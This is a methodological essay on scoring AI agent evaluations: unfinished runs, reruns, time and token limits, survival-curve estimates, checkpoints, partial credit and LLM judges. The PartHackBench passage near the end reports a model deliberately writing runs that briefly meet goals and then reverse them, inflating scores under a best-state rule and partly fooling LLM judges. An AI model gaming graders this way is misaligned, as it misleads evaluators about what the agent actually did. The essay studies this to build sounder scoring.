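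Excluding unfinished runs can also distort the measured effect of a change to the agent. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave their smallest model 20 minutes instead of 5, more of its runs finished, but the average score of the finished runs fell by 0.067. The extra time might have made the agent's work worse, or it might have let weaker runs finish and enter the average. To check, they looked only at combinations of settings with at least three finished runs under every time limit. The average for these was 0.81 with 5 minutes and 0.82 with 20, so they concluded that the change in which runs finished explained part of the drop.

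Even purely random outages are more likely to interrupt long runs than short ones. With a 2% chance of an outage each hour, a half-hour run has a 1% chance of being lost, and an eight-hour run has a 15% chance ($1 - 0.98^8$). Excluding the lost runs therefore shifts the average towards short tasks, which are usually easier. The evaluator can correct this by averaging the runs of each task first and then averaging across tasks. This correction fails if the slower attempts at a task are also the worse ones, or if a task has lost all its runs.

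A log-analysis pipeline that drops incomplete runs should not be used unchanged to compute a score. Dubois and colleagues reasonably left incomplete runs out of their search for refusals, and Buchanan and colleagues removed infrastructure failures to study how agents fail, but neither filter was meant to produce a success rate. With 27% of runs removed and, say, 60% of the rest passing, the pass rate over all runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

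### One set of runs, two winners

In this invented example, agents X and Y each have 100 scheduled runs on the same tasks.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 60 | 66 |
| Failures | 25 | 32 |
| Unfinished | 15 | 2 |
| Score, excluding unfinished runs | 70.6% | 67.3% |
| Score, counting them as failures | 60% | 66% |
| Bounds | 60–75% | 66–68% |

X leads if the evaluator excludes the unfinished runs, and Y leads if the evaluator counts them as failures. The bounds overlap, so the data alone do not show which is better. X would certainly lead if at least 9 of its 15 unfinished runs would have passed, and Y would certainly lead if no more than 5 would have. Excluding the unfinished runs amounts to assuming that 10 or 11 of X's would have passed.

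The logs can help narrow these bounds. Suppose 12 of X's unfinished runs reached the token limit before completing the task, while provider outages ended its other 3 and both of Y's. The 12 are failures, so X has 60 passes, 37 failures and 3 unknown results. Its pass rate is then between 60% and 63%, and Y leads regardless of how the unknown runs would have ended.

If outages had ended all 15 of X's runs, the evaluator could not determine the winner from the logs and would need to repeat all 17 unfinished runs, including Y's.

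### Who decides on a rerun

Reruns can inflate a score if the evaluator uses them only after bad results. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs. If the evaluator reruns every failure once and keeps any pass, the expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%.

Few evaluators would do that deliberately, but a milder version can happen by accident. Suppose brief network faults occur in 10% of runs and have no effect on the results. An evaluator who investigates only the failures will find the faults in those runs, blame them and rerun the affected runs, while leaving passes with the same fault unchanged. The expected score rises from 60% to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 62.4%, which gives the agent a 2.4-point advantage over an equally capable agent whose failures were not investigated.

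The harness should therefore decide whether to repeat a run based only on why the run ended. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, a run that ended in an infrastructure failure would get one rerun, and the researchers would keep both records. Liu and colleagues fix the replacement run in advance and use its result whatever it is. If a person must judge a doubtful case, the evaluator should hide both the run's score and the agent's identity from that person.

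Reusing a random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, does not guarantee an identical run. Zhu and colleagues repeated 11 runs with the same seeds because of an administrative mix-up. The three pairs run on the same machine were identical, but all eight pairs run on machines with different graphics drivers diverged. Five of the eight differed in their score or in whether the agent had received a correction to the task. The researchers used a table they had drawn up before the runs to decide which copy to keep, so the results could not influence the choice.

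Evaluators should not rerun runs that reach a limit. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each combination of settings five times on each task, and in 42% of cases some of the five runs finished and others did not, so an evaluator who repeats timed-out runs will often get one that finishes. Repeating every timed-out run until it finishes costs more than excluding the timeouts and gives the same expected score on each task, so it introduces the same bias.

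Rerunning attempts after random outages can introduce a weaker form of this bias, because short attempts are more likely than long ones to finish before the next outage. Resuming from a saved state avoids this bias where the software allows it. In an earlier version of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues used continuation runs for the model Kimi K3 on 16 of 32 tasks and did not score the interrupted runs.

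Readers can check for selective reruns only if the evaluator accounts for every scheduled run. Liu and colleagues say they will release all their runs, including the failed and replaced ones. For the invented agent X, the evaluator could briefly report that of 100 scheduled runs, 85 finished, 12 reached the token limit and counted as failures, and 3 ended in outages and were replaced. The report would also list the result of each replacement.

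## Setting run limits and showing how results depend on them

An agent that fails a task with a ten-minute limit might succeed with a twenty-minute one. Evaluators need some limit, because a stuck agent can otherwise run up costs indefinitely. But both the size of the limit and the resource it restricts can change which agent scores higher.

### What each kind of limit measures

| Limit | What it counts | Agents it favours |
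|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Everything from start to stop, including queues | Those on fast, uncrowded servers |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting | Those that write and run tools quickly |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes, or only what it writes | Those that write little or keep a short record |
| Steps | Calls to the model | Those that do a lot in each call |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their price | Those with cheap models |

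Clock time matters to a user with a deadline, but it includes delays that have nothing to do with the agent. The Inspect harness also offers a working-time limit. UK AISI defines working time as clock time minus the time a run spends waiting, such as when it waits for a free model connection or for a person to approve an action. A run with 10 minutes of work and 15 minutes in a queue would exceed a 20-minute clock limit but not a 20-minute working-time limit.

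Inspect can undercount working time because it does not track everything an agent does. If a program keeps running in the background while the agent waits for a connection, Inspect does not count that time. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators to limit clock time too. Its example allows 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of clock time.

Inspect's token limit normally counts both what the model reads and what it writes. Because the model rereads its growing record at every step, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the count, which penalizes agents that take many small steps. A limit on output tokens avoids this, and Inspect can also apply a compromise, such as counting each input token as a tenth of a token.

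Token limits do not restrict the time that tools take. *Timely Machine* (2026) splits an agent's total time into generation and tool use, summed over its steps:

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i} t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + \sum_{i} t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}$$

A token limit restricts only the time an agent spends generating text. Wiedmann and colleagues limited clock time instead, because their agents spent most of their time running code. They also rejected a step limit, since one step might read a file and another might train a model.

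A step limit favours agents that request several tool calls at once. Inspect's message limit favours them less, because it counts each tool result as a separate message. Requesting four tool calls together instead of one at a time reduces the step count from four to one, but the message count only from eight to five.

Inspect calculates cost from token counts and prices, so a cost limit doesn't cover the computers that run the tools. In UK AISI's example price list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tokens cost 20 times as much as GPT-6 Luna tokens, so the same $2 limit allows Luna 20 times as many tokens. A price cut could raise an agent's score even if the agent stayed the same.

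Whether a run limit applies to time or tokens can matter a great deal when comparing two agents of similar ability. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents an hour for each of 85 tasks repairing or completing scientific software. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% and OpenAI's Astra solved 63.1%. On average, Fable took 1.8 times as long per task as Astra, cost 2.2 times as much and wrote 6.2 times as many tokens. A tight limit on output tokens would therefore probably lower Fable's score much more than a tight limit on time.

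If an evaluation has several limits, different agents may run into different ones. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), some configurations of the model GLM often ran out of time on software tasks, while some configurations of Devstral often ran out of steps. Reporting only that both agents "reached a limit" would hide this difference.

### A score belongs to an agent and a limit

Buchanan and colleagues tested how much the time limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1 affect its results. At the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic scaffold. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap was about 30 points. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT 5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini, so most of Codex's apparent advantage came from speed.

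They also measured how many tasks six agents could solve at each budget, counting a task as solved if at least one of several runs succeeded. GLM 5.1 and GPT 5.4 both solved many tasks, but GLM 5.1 did so on a much smaller budget than the other agents. Smaller open models kept improving as the budget grew, but levelled off at fewer solved tasks. Few runs timed out at the largest budget, except for the smallest models, so most remaining failures had other causes. The researchers call a fixed budget an "arbitrary operating point".

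Sometimes there is no sign of levelling off within the range tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the tokens spent, up to 50 million. If $b$ is the number of tokens, this means

$$\text{performance} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} b$$

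Every doubling of the budget then adds the same amount, $0.30\beta$. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens gains as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. The pattern must end eventually, because no agent can complete more than the whole task, but it gives no reason to stop at any particular budget below 50 million. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that most evaluations underestimate what agents could do without a budget limit.

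On other tasks, the completion rate levels off early. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 on professional desktop software with a limit of 300 steps. The model had completed 17.0% of tasks by step 25, 34.3% by step 100 and 35.7% by step 181, and it completed no more after step 200. A 100-step limit would have missed few completions, but longer runs were needed to show that.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a token limit that stops an agent early undermines a claim about its general ability. If the claim is only about the agent with that budget, the score can be accurate, but it may not predict how the agent performs when users allow more tokens.

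### Drawing success against budget

Rather than report one score, an evaluator can show the share of runs that had succeeded by each budget. Let $T_i$ be the amount of time, tokens or money that run $i$ had used when it succeeded, with $T_i = \infty$ if it never would. For $N$ runs, the curve is

$$F(b) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } T_i \le b}{N}$$

Failed runs stay in the denominator, so the curve may not reach 100%. The table shows points on the curves of two invented agents, each with 100 runs and a two-hour limit.

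| Budget | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% | 15% |
| 20 minutes | 48% | 32% |
| 30 minutes | 52% | 45% |
| 60 minutes | 55% | 60% |
| 120 minutes | 56% | 72% |

A leads by 25 points at 10 minutes, but B leads by 16 at 120 minutes. A is therefore the better choice for someone who needs an answer during a phone call, and B for someone who can leave the agent running over lunch. If a leaderboard used only one limit, readers would see one agent ahead and couldn't tell that the order can change.

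The curves of Fable and Astra cross in the same way. After 10 minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% of the 85 tasks set by Geng and colleagues, and Fable had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Astra's early lead of about 20 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Fable's final lead is only three or four tasks and comes from a single attempt at each task, so it could be due to chance.

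Geng and colleagues drew these curves from one-hour runs and did not test the agents under shorter limits. An agent that knows it has only 10 minutes may work differently from one that has an hour. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using separate runs at limits of 10 to 50 decisions and telling the agent its limit each time. Its new search agent led a conventional one by 12 to 13 percentage points at limits of 30 or more, but at 10 decisions it scored 35.2% and the conventional agent scored 39.1%. That gap is only five of the 128 tasks, so the conventional agent's lead at 10 decisions is uncertain.

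Scoring existing runs at shorter budgets costs much less than doing new runs, but the evaluator needs to apply a consistent rule. *CheckerBench* (2026) counts a run at a given budget only if it had finished by then, subtracts time spent in queues, and keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator. An evaluator can also grade saved copies of the agent's work at each budget, as *SceneActBench* (2026) does for tasks in 3D scenes. Scores for these copies can fall as the budget grows, because agents sometimes spoil good work. On one type of task, the change in score between 10 and 150 steps ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1.

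### What a stopped run reveals

If a run reaches a 30-minute limit without success, the evaluator knows only that $T_i$ exceeds 30 minutes. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses the same idea, with a "censoring time" that limits how many interactions an agent may have on each task.

Scoring censored runs as failures can harm a model trained on those scores. Geng and colleagues trained a small model to repair scientific code and at first penalized runs that hit a limit. The model began to write shorter turns, so more runs used up their allowed turns, and its average reward fell below the starting level. The researchers then kept these runs in the average but stopped training on their text. On unseen tasks from one codebase, the average reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857.

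If every run has the same limit, censoring causes no difficulty up to that limit, and $F(b)$ is a simple count. $F(b)$ is harder to calculate when the limits differ. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent four runs of a task with a 15-minute limit, finds this too short, and gives it four more with a 60-minute limit. Two of the first four runs succeed and two reach their limit. Three of the second four succeed and one reaches its limit.

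The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, uses each run for as long as the evaluator observed it. At each success, it multiplies the share of runs still without success by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not succeed at that moment:

$$1 - \hat{F}(b) = \prod_{t_j \le b}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of runs that succeed at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number still going just before it.

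| Minute | Event | Runs still going before it | Estimated share without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Success | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 8 | Success | 7 | 0.875 × 6/7 = 0.750 |
| 10 | Success | 6 | 0.750 × 5/6 = 0.625 |
| 15 | Two runs reach their limit | 5 | 0.625 |
| 20 | Success | 3 | 0.625 × 2/3 = 0.417 |
| 40 | Success | 2 | 0.417 × 1/2 = 0.208 |
| 60 | One run reaches its limit | 1 | 0.208 |

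The estimated success rate at 60 minutes is 1 − 0.208, or about 79%. Counting all three stopped runs as failures gives 5/8, or 62.5%, and leaving them out gives 100%. The estimate is higher than 62.5% because it assumes that the two runs stopped at 15 minutes would have done as well as the three that continued. Two of those three succeeded, so the estimate adds 1.33 expected successes to the five observed, and 6.33/8 is about 79%.

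This assumption is reasonable if the evaluator fixed the limits without regard to how the runs were going. It fails if someone stops runs that look hopeless. It can also fail when an evaluator pools tasks with different limits, because the tasks with short limits may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Where the Kaplan-Meier estimate misleads

Agents can also end a run themselves by giving up or submitting a wrong answer. Suppose all eight runs had a 60-minute limit, and the two that ended at minute 15 ended because the agent submitted a wrong answer. Those two runs can no longer succeed, so the success rate at 60 minutes is exactly 5/8, or 62.5%, but the evaluator would still estimate 79% if they labeled these runs as censored.

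The evaluator can correct this by keeping such runs in the "still going" count until the limit they would have reached. The count is then 5 at minute 20 and 4 at minute 40, so the share without success falls to 0.625 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.375, the correct value. Without this correction, an agent that often submits wrong answers early would get credit for successes it had made impossible.

The method is simpler to apply in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which measures how long agents wait before making a claim that ends the episode. An episode ends only with the claim or at step 20, so every episode without a claim is censored at step 20.

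Some runs would also never succeed at any budget. A patient who is alive at the end of a medical study will eventually die, but an agent may never solve its task. The Kaplan-Meier estimate does not assume that every run would eventually succeed, but a projection beyond the longest limit might. In the eight-run example, the last run might succeed at minute 61 or repeat the same mistake forever. A single run that never succeeds makes the average time to success infinite, so the evaluator can instead report how many runs succeeded by the limit and the median time those runs took.

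### Whether to tell the agent its limit

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent does better when it knows its budget. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* on 136 short program repairs, running each task four times in every condition. Their main agent used a small open Qwen model, and the limit allowed about two attempts at a repair.

| Limit enforced? | Sentence added to the instructions | Runs solved |
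|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | The token budget | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | The token budget | 57.9% |
| Yes | An unrelated remark of the same length | 60.7% |

Results were 4.4 points better when the limit was announced, but the unrelated remark helped more. The announcement scored 2.8 points below the remark (95% confidence interval for the difference: −6.2 to +0.7), so any benefit from the budget information itself is very small at best. A running countdown did no better than a neutral message at each turn. However, an agent with two attempts has little to plan, so these results may not carry over to long tasks.

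Raising a run limit does not help an agent that doesn't try to use the extra budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a standard scaffold, made about 14 searches whether its budget was 30 or 100 tool calls, and that its accuracy barely changed. Making agents aware of their budget improved performance.

Agents also differ in how well they can use the information. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict how much more budget they would need, and found that this skill correlated only weakly with general strength (about 0.35). *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on a task for a stated time. GPT-6 Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9.

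Asking an agent to use the full time is different from giving it a limit. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. Asking for about 16 times as long raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks. An evaluator who announces a limit should add that the agent may stop as soon as it has finished.

For most evaluations, I would announce the limit if real users would, and let the agent check how much of it is left. *MorpheusAI* (2026), a test of agents that build models of living tissue, gives each run four hours, lets the agent check the time left, and blocks new simulations in the last ten minutes so that the agent can finish its work. Apart from the stated limit, evaluators should keep the instructions the same at every budget. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) used different instructions for its 20-minute runs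 than for its shorter ones, so we can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the instructions.

### Signs that a limit is too tight

A high share of stopped runs suggests that the limit may be too low, but a stuck agent will reach any limit. The evaluator should therefore read the end of some stopped runs. If the agent was still passing new tests or narrowing down a fault, the limit probably prevented some successes. If it was repeating the same failed command, more time would probably not have helped.

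Even supposedly unlimited runs can have this problem. In the study by Nabi and colleagues, runs without an enforced budget still had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and 136 of the 544 runs in the main comparison reached it. Only 144 of the 544 failed, so nearly all the failures were runs stopped at the ceiling. The researchers acknowledge that the enforced budget may lower scores by more than the 20 points they measured.

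The curve also shows how much the score depends on speed. If an agent becomes $s$ times as fast without changing how it works, its score at limit $b$ rises from $F(b)$ to $F(sb)$. Doubling the speed of the invented agent B would raise its 10-minute score from 15% to 32%, but its 60-minute score only from 60% to 72%. As Kirgis and colleagues observe, small efficiency gains can produce large differences in accuracy when most failures are interrupted runs. An evaluator can check for this by re-scoring the existing runs as if the limit had been 10% or 20% shorter. A large drop means that the curve is still steep at the limit and that the score depends heavily on speed.

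The most direct test of a run limit is to raise it for a sample of runs. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write new training tasks at the right level of difficulty for another model, and agents can judge the difficulty only by running that model on their drafts. When the agent Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The ranking of the three task groups by score also changed, so the conclusion about which kind of work suited the agent also depended on the limit. The two sets of runs differed in some other ways, but such a large rise suggests that 45 minutes was too short.

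A time limit that leaves room for the reference solution can still be too short, because an agent also needs time to find the solution. Timeouts remained the most common failure in Terminal-Bench even after Buchanan and colleagues fixed its limits to leave room for the reference solutions. By contrast, only 4 of 600 runs in *MorpheusAI* reached the four-hour limit, so a longer limit could hardly have changed the results.

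If the evaluator can do only one set of runs, a generous limit is usually better, because the evaluator can estimate results at shorter limits from long runs. Short runs don't show how the agent would have done with more time.

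## Writing checkpoints and awarding partial credit

On long tasks, pass-or-fail scoring gives most runs a zero. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment. Only 50 of the 782 runs scored close enough to full marks to count as solved, but another 491 made measurable progress. Scorers can use checkpoints to credit that progress, provided each checkpoint tests something worth crediting.

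### What makes a checkpoint sound

The grader has to be able to observe whether a run met a checkpoint. For example, it can observe whether a refund matches the amount the policy allows, but not whether the agent "understood the refund policy".

A checkpoint should also test what the user asked for. In an example from *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long desktop tasks, the user asks for the shortest walking route. A check of only the stops along the way would also give credit for a driving route. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) use a language model to write checklists. Each item must quote the part of the task instructions it comes from, and a program rejects any item whose quotation does not appear in the instructions.

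A good checkpoint lets the agent use any method. In the *DeepRed* hacking challenges, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for results such as gaining command-line access to the target, whichever tool the agent used.

Finally, an agent that does nothing should score zero. The evaluator can test this by running the grader on the untouched starting environment, which should meet none of the checkpoints. Qin and colleagues scored four runs in which the agent did no real work, and all four got zero.

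Here is an invented office task. A folder holds 40 supplier invoices, and a manager asks an agent to list them in a spreadsheet with number, supplier, date and amount. The agent should also add a total for each supplier, flag any invoice that appears in the company's list of past payments, and email the file to Dana in finance. Five checkpoints could cover this:

1. The spreadsheet lists each of the 40 invoice numbers exactly once.
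2. The supplier, date and amount in every row match the invoice.
3. Every supplier has a total that equals the sum of its rows.
4. Flags mark all the invoices that the company has already paid, and no others.
5. Dana has received an email with the spreadsheet attached, and nobody else has received it.

Checkpoint 3 compares the totals with the agent's own rows, so a single misread amount costs one checkpoint and not two.

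A first draft might have split checkpoint 5 into "Dana has received the spreadsheet" and "Nobody else has received the spreadsheet". The second is a bad checkpoint because it is true before the agent starts, so an idle agent would score 1/6. A single checkpoint that requires both conditions still penalizes sending the file to the wrong person, but gives an idle agent no credit.

### Three benchmark designs

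| | *OSWorld 2.0* | *DeepRed* | *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 desktop workflows | 10 hacking challenges | 46 command-line projects |
| Checkpoints | About 27 yes-or-no checks per task | A sequence of yes-or-no milestones | A few subtasks, each scored from 0 to 1 |
| Evidence | End state | Summary of the transcript | End state |
| Order | Any | Follows the one known solution | Does not affect the score |
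| Best result | 20.6% of tasks completed in full | 35% of milestones on average | 28.3% of tasks with a score of at least 0.95 |

*OSWorld 2.0* checks only the end state because agents can reach it by different routes. Programs do most of the checking. A language model handles questions such as whether an email suits its context. These questions account for 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of any task's score. Before the researchers accept a task, a coding agent writes tests for the scoring rules, two people complete the task, and several agents attempt it. The researchers look for ways to earn credit without doing the work and for correct work that the checks would reject.

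*DeepRed* needs the transcript because a milestone such as finding a password may leave no trace on the target machine. Its checkpoints come from published solutions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues could use a fixed sequence of checkpoints because each of the ten challenges had a single solution path. For challenges with several paths, they recommend a separate sequence for each path, since a published solution may describe only one. A run could then receive its highest score from any one path.

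*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* combines the subtask scores $r_k$ into a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weights $w_k$ are equal by default, and a task counts as solved if $R$ is at least 0.95. Grok 4.5 solved 28.3% of the tasks, and the average across models was 6.4%. Requiring a perfect score lowers these figures to 19.6% and 3.2%. With equal weights and yes-or-no subtasks, an agent can miss one subtask and still reach 0.95 only if the task has at least 20. The threshold is therefore lenient mainly where a subtask has a graded score, such as one based on how closely a result matches a published figure.

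In 518 of the 660 unsolved runs, the agent was still working when the 90-minute limit expired. Most of these runs were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version with 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra solved 48.1% of the tasks at the 0.95 threshold. On 30 tasks where the agent must reproduce the behaviour of a program it cannot see, models averaged 22% with pass-or-fail scoring and 65% on a ladder of six stages. If every passing run got full marks on the ladder, the failing runs averaged about 55%. How much real progress that represents depends on how hard the early stages are.

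### Credit for the past or the present

An agent can meet a checkpoint and later undo it. The evaluator therefore has to choose between giving credit for anything the agent ever achieved, for the best state it reached, and for what still holds at the end. Let $c_j(t)$ be 1 if checkpoint $j$ holds at time $t$ and 0 if not, with $m$ checkpoints and a run that ends at time $T$. The three scores are

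$$S_{\text{ever}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_t c_j(t), \qquad S_{\text{best}} = \max_t \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} c_j(t), \qquad S_{\text{end}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} c_j(T)$$

Suppose the agent with the invoices goes wrong while tidying up its spreadsheet:

| Minute | What the agent does | Checkpoints that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Completes the rows and types in the totals | 1, 2, 3 |
| 25 | Sorts the supplier column but not the other columns | 1 |
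| 30 | Emails the file to Dana and stops | 1, 5 |

The run met four different checkpoints at some point, so $S_{\text{ever}}$ is 80%. It never met more than three at once, so $S_{\text{best}}$ is 60%. The spreadsheet Dana receives lists the wrong suppliers, and only $S_{\text{end}}$, which is 40%, reflects this.

*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) measured how much a run's score can gain from credit for what happened earlier in the run. It compared honest runs with runs designed to inflate their scores, pairing them only when both ended with exactly the same goals met and the same goals credited to the agent rather than to someone else. Otherwise, an inflated run might have scored higher because it had done more of the task.

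In small tasks with three to five goals, agents create, change, delete and restore records. In a typical pair of runs, both end with two of three goals met, but the inflated run briefly meets the third and then reverses it. Scoring the best state each run reached gives the honest run 2/3 and the inflated run 1, an inflation of 0.33. Scoring the end state gives both 2/3.

The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro had three attempts at writing an inflated run for each of 18 tasks and produced a valid match for 15. When past achievements kept their credit, the inflated runs scored 0.252 higher on average (95% confidence interval: 0.154 to 0.351). The gain was above 0.10 in ten of the 15 pairs and reached 0.60 in one. The model wrote these runs to exploit the scoring rule, so the result shows how large the rule's error can be but not how often ordinary agents benefit from it.

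The researchers also took 14 honest runs and added a step to each that undid a goal the agent had met. Scoring by the best state reached detected none of the 14 reversals, and scoring by the end state detected all of them. Both results follow from the definitions, since the best score in a run can't fall when the agent takes another step.

The results for LLM judges are empirical rather than true by definition. Two judges asked to score partial completion detected 10 and 12 of the 14 reversals. The inflated runs raised their scores by only about 0.02 on average, but by 0.07 and 0.05 when the attacking model targeted each judge directly. Judges therefore resist this kind of inflation fairly well but are not immune to it.

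Outside such tests, agents' scores fall less often than they rise during a run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* scored each run every 30 minutes. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles where a later move can spoil the position, while 267 runs gained more than 0.05 after the first half hour. Counting a task as solved once the run reached 0.95, instead of judging it by the final score, changed no model's total by more than one task.

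Models can still differ in how much of their peak score they lose. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on research and engineering tasks and found that they kept between 80% and 99% of their peak scores until the end. The study measures the best score so far separately from the share of the peak that is kept. Using both measures is more informative than choosing one, because an agent that finds good solutions and then spoils them needs a different fix from one that never finds any.

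For a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, credit should depend on its final state. If a checkpoint is an event or discovery that later actions don't undo, such as breaking into a machine, the agent should get credit for having reached it at any point in the run. The evaluator should label which kind each checkpoint is, because applying one rule to all of them will often score some incorrectly.

### Weights, essential requirements and completion bonuses

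Equal weights make the score depend on how finely the evaluator divides the task. Suppose an agent meets every invoice checkpoint except the fourth, which requires it to flag invoices the company has already paid. It scores 4/5, or 80%. If the evaluator splits checkpoint 2 into separate checks for supplier, date and amount, the same run scores 6/7, or 86%.

Explicit weights can reflect how much each requirement matters. If $c_j$ is 1 when the run meets checkpoint $j$ and 0 when it does not, the weighted checkpoint score is

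$$C = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Some requirements are so important that missing one should cancel all other credit. If $E$ is the set of essential checkpoints, the score becomes

$$S = C \times \prod_{j \in E} c_j$$

The product is 1 if the run meets every essential checkpoint and 0 otherwise. A completion bonus instead reserves a share $\beta$ of the score for runs that meet every checkpoint:

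$$S = (1-\beta)\,C + \beta F$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the run meets every checkpoint and 0 if it misses any. The table shows the same invoice run's score under each rule.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4/5 | 80% |
| Weights of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 | (1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/8 | 62.5% |
| Equal weights, checkpoint 4 essential | 4/5 × 0 | 0% |
| Equal weights, half the score reserved for completion | 0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 0 | 40% |
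| Pass at 0.95 or above | 0.80 is below 0.95 | Fail |

Which of these scores is correct depends on how Dana uses the spreadsheet. If she pays invoices straight from it, the company may pay some suppliers twice, so zero is reasonable. If she checks every invoice against the payment list anyway, the agent has saved her most of the work, and 80% is more reasonable.

Published benchmarks use milder or more specific versions of these rules. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gives the final goal extra weight where the designers think it necessary. It also puts most of the weight on hidden test cases, so an agent can't score well by fitting its work to the examples it can see. *Beyond Final Scores* measures how reliably agents carry out their ideas, with the essential requirement that the program runs and, where the task has a test for correctness, gives correct results. An attempt that doesn't meet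 this requirement gets no credit.

Avoiding damage to the user's other interests could also be an essential requirement. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent could publish a software project but leak a secret access key from one of its files. The benchmark reports such side effects separately from the task score, so a reader who looks only at the score will miss them. Making it essential to avoid them would include them in the score, but a faulty check on any essential requirement can fail a good run by itself. An evaluator should therefore have only a few essential requirements and test their checks more thoroughly than the rest.

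Qin and colleagues offer a variant of their checklist score that includes a small completion bonus. After a judge has scored the checklist, a program adds the benchmark's official verdict as one more item. A run that meets all nine items on its checklist but fails the official test gets 9/10 instead of 9/9. This prevents a failed run from getting a perfect score, but the size of the deduction depends on the checklist's length. Their checklists have between 4 and 15 items, so a failed run that appears to meet all of them would score between 80% (4/5) and 94% (15/16).

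### How well language models label checkpoints

A checkpoint gives an LLM judge a narrower question than "Did the agent succeed?", but the judge still needs validation, as any transcript grader does. *OSWorld 2.0* compared four judge models with people on three states from each of 20 tasks. These states were saved partway through agent runs, and others were added by hand where needed. The judges agreed with the human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints.

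Judging a transcript is harder. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 67,264 human labels on agent runs for 305 desktop tasks. Each task has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with people 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for a second person working independently.

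The same judge was much worse at telling whether a subgoal was possible at all. A subgoal is impossible if, for example, it requires a menu option that does not exist. The judge scored 62 on a measure that balances both kinds of error, while people scored 92. It labeled subgoals impossible in 5% of cases, compared with 15% for people. Wang and colleagues therefore use human labels to determine which subgoals are possible, and use the judge only to determine which ones the agent completed.

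With 94.1% of labels correct, the headline score, which is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every possible subgoal, can still be wrong. If errors were independent, all nine labels for a task would be correct only about 58% of the time (0.941⁹). The true figure is probably higher because errors are likely to cluster in difficult runs, and a wrong label changes the headline score only if it changes whether the whole task counts as complete. A single mistake has less effect on the share of subgoals completed. For each task, the judge's figure for this share differed from the human one by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points between two people.

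In *DeepRed*, one language model summarises the transcript and another labels the milestones from the summary. The best pair of models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 with human raters, who reached 0.78 with each other. The choice of summariser was critical, since a judge can't give credit for a password that the summary leaves out. All four judges agreed with people less often than chance would predict when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, but their kappas were between 0.49 and 0.72 when Gemini 3 Flash did.

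The method by Qin and colleagues lets the judge answer "abstain" when the transcript does not contain enough evidence. Only tool results and file contents count as evidence, not the agent's claims. The score is the number of items met divided by the number that the judge could decide:

$$S = \frac{\text{items met}}{\text{items met} + \text{items not met}}$$

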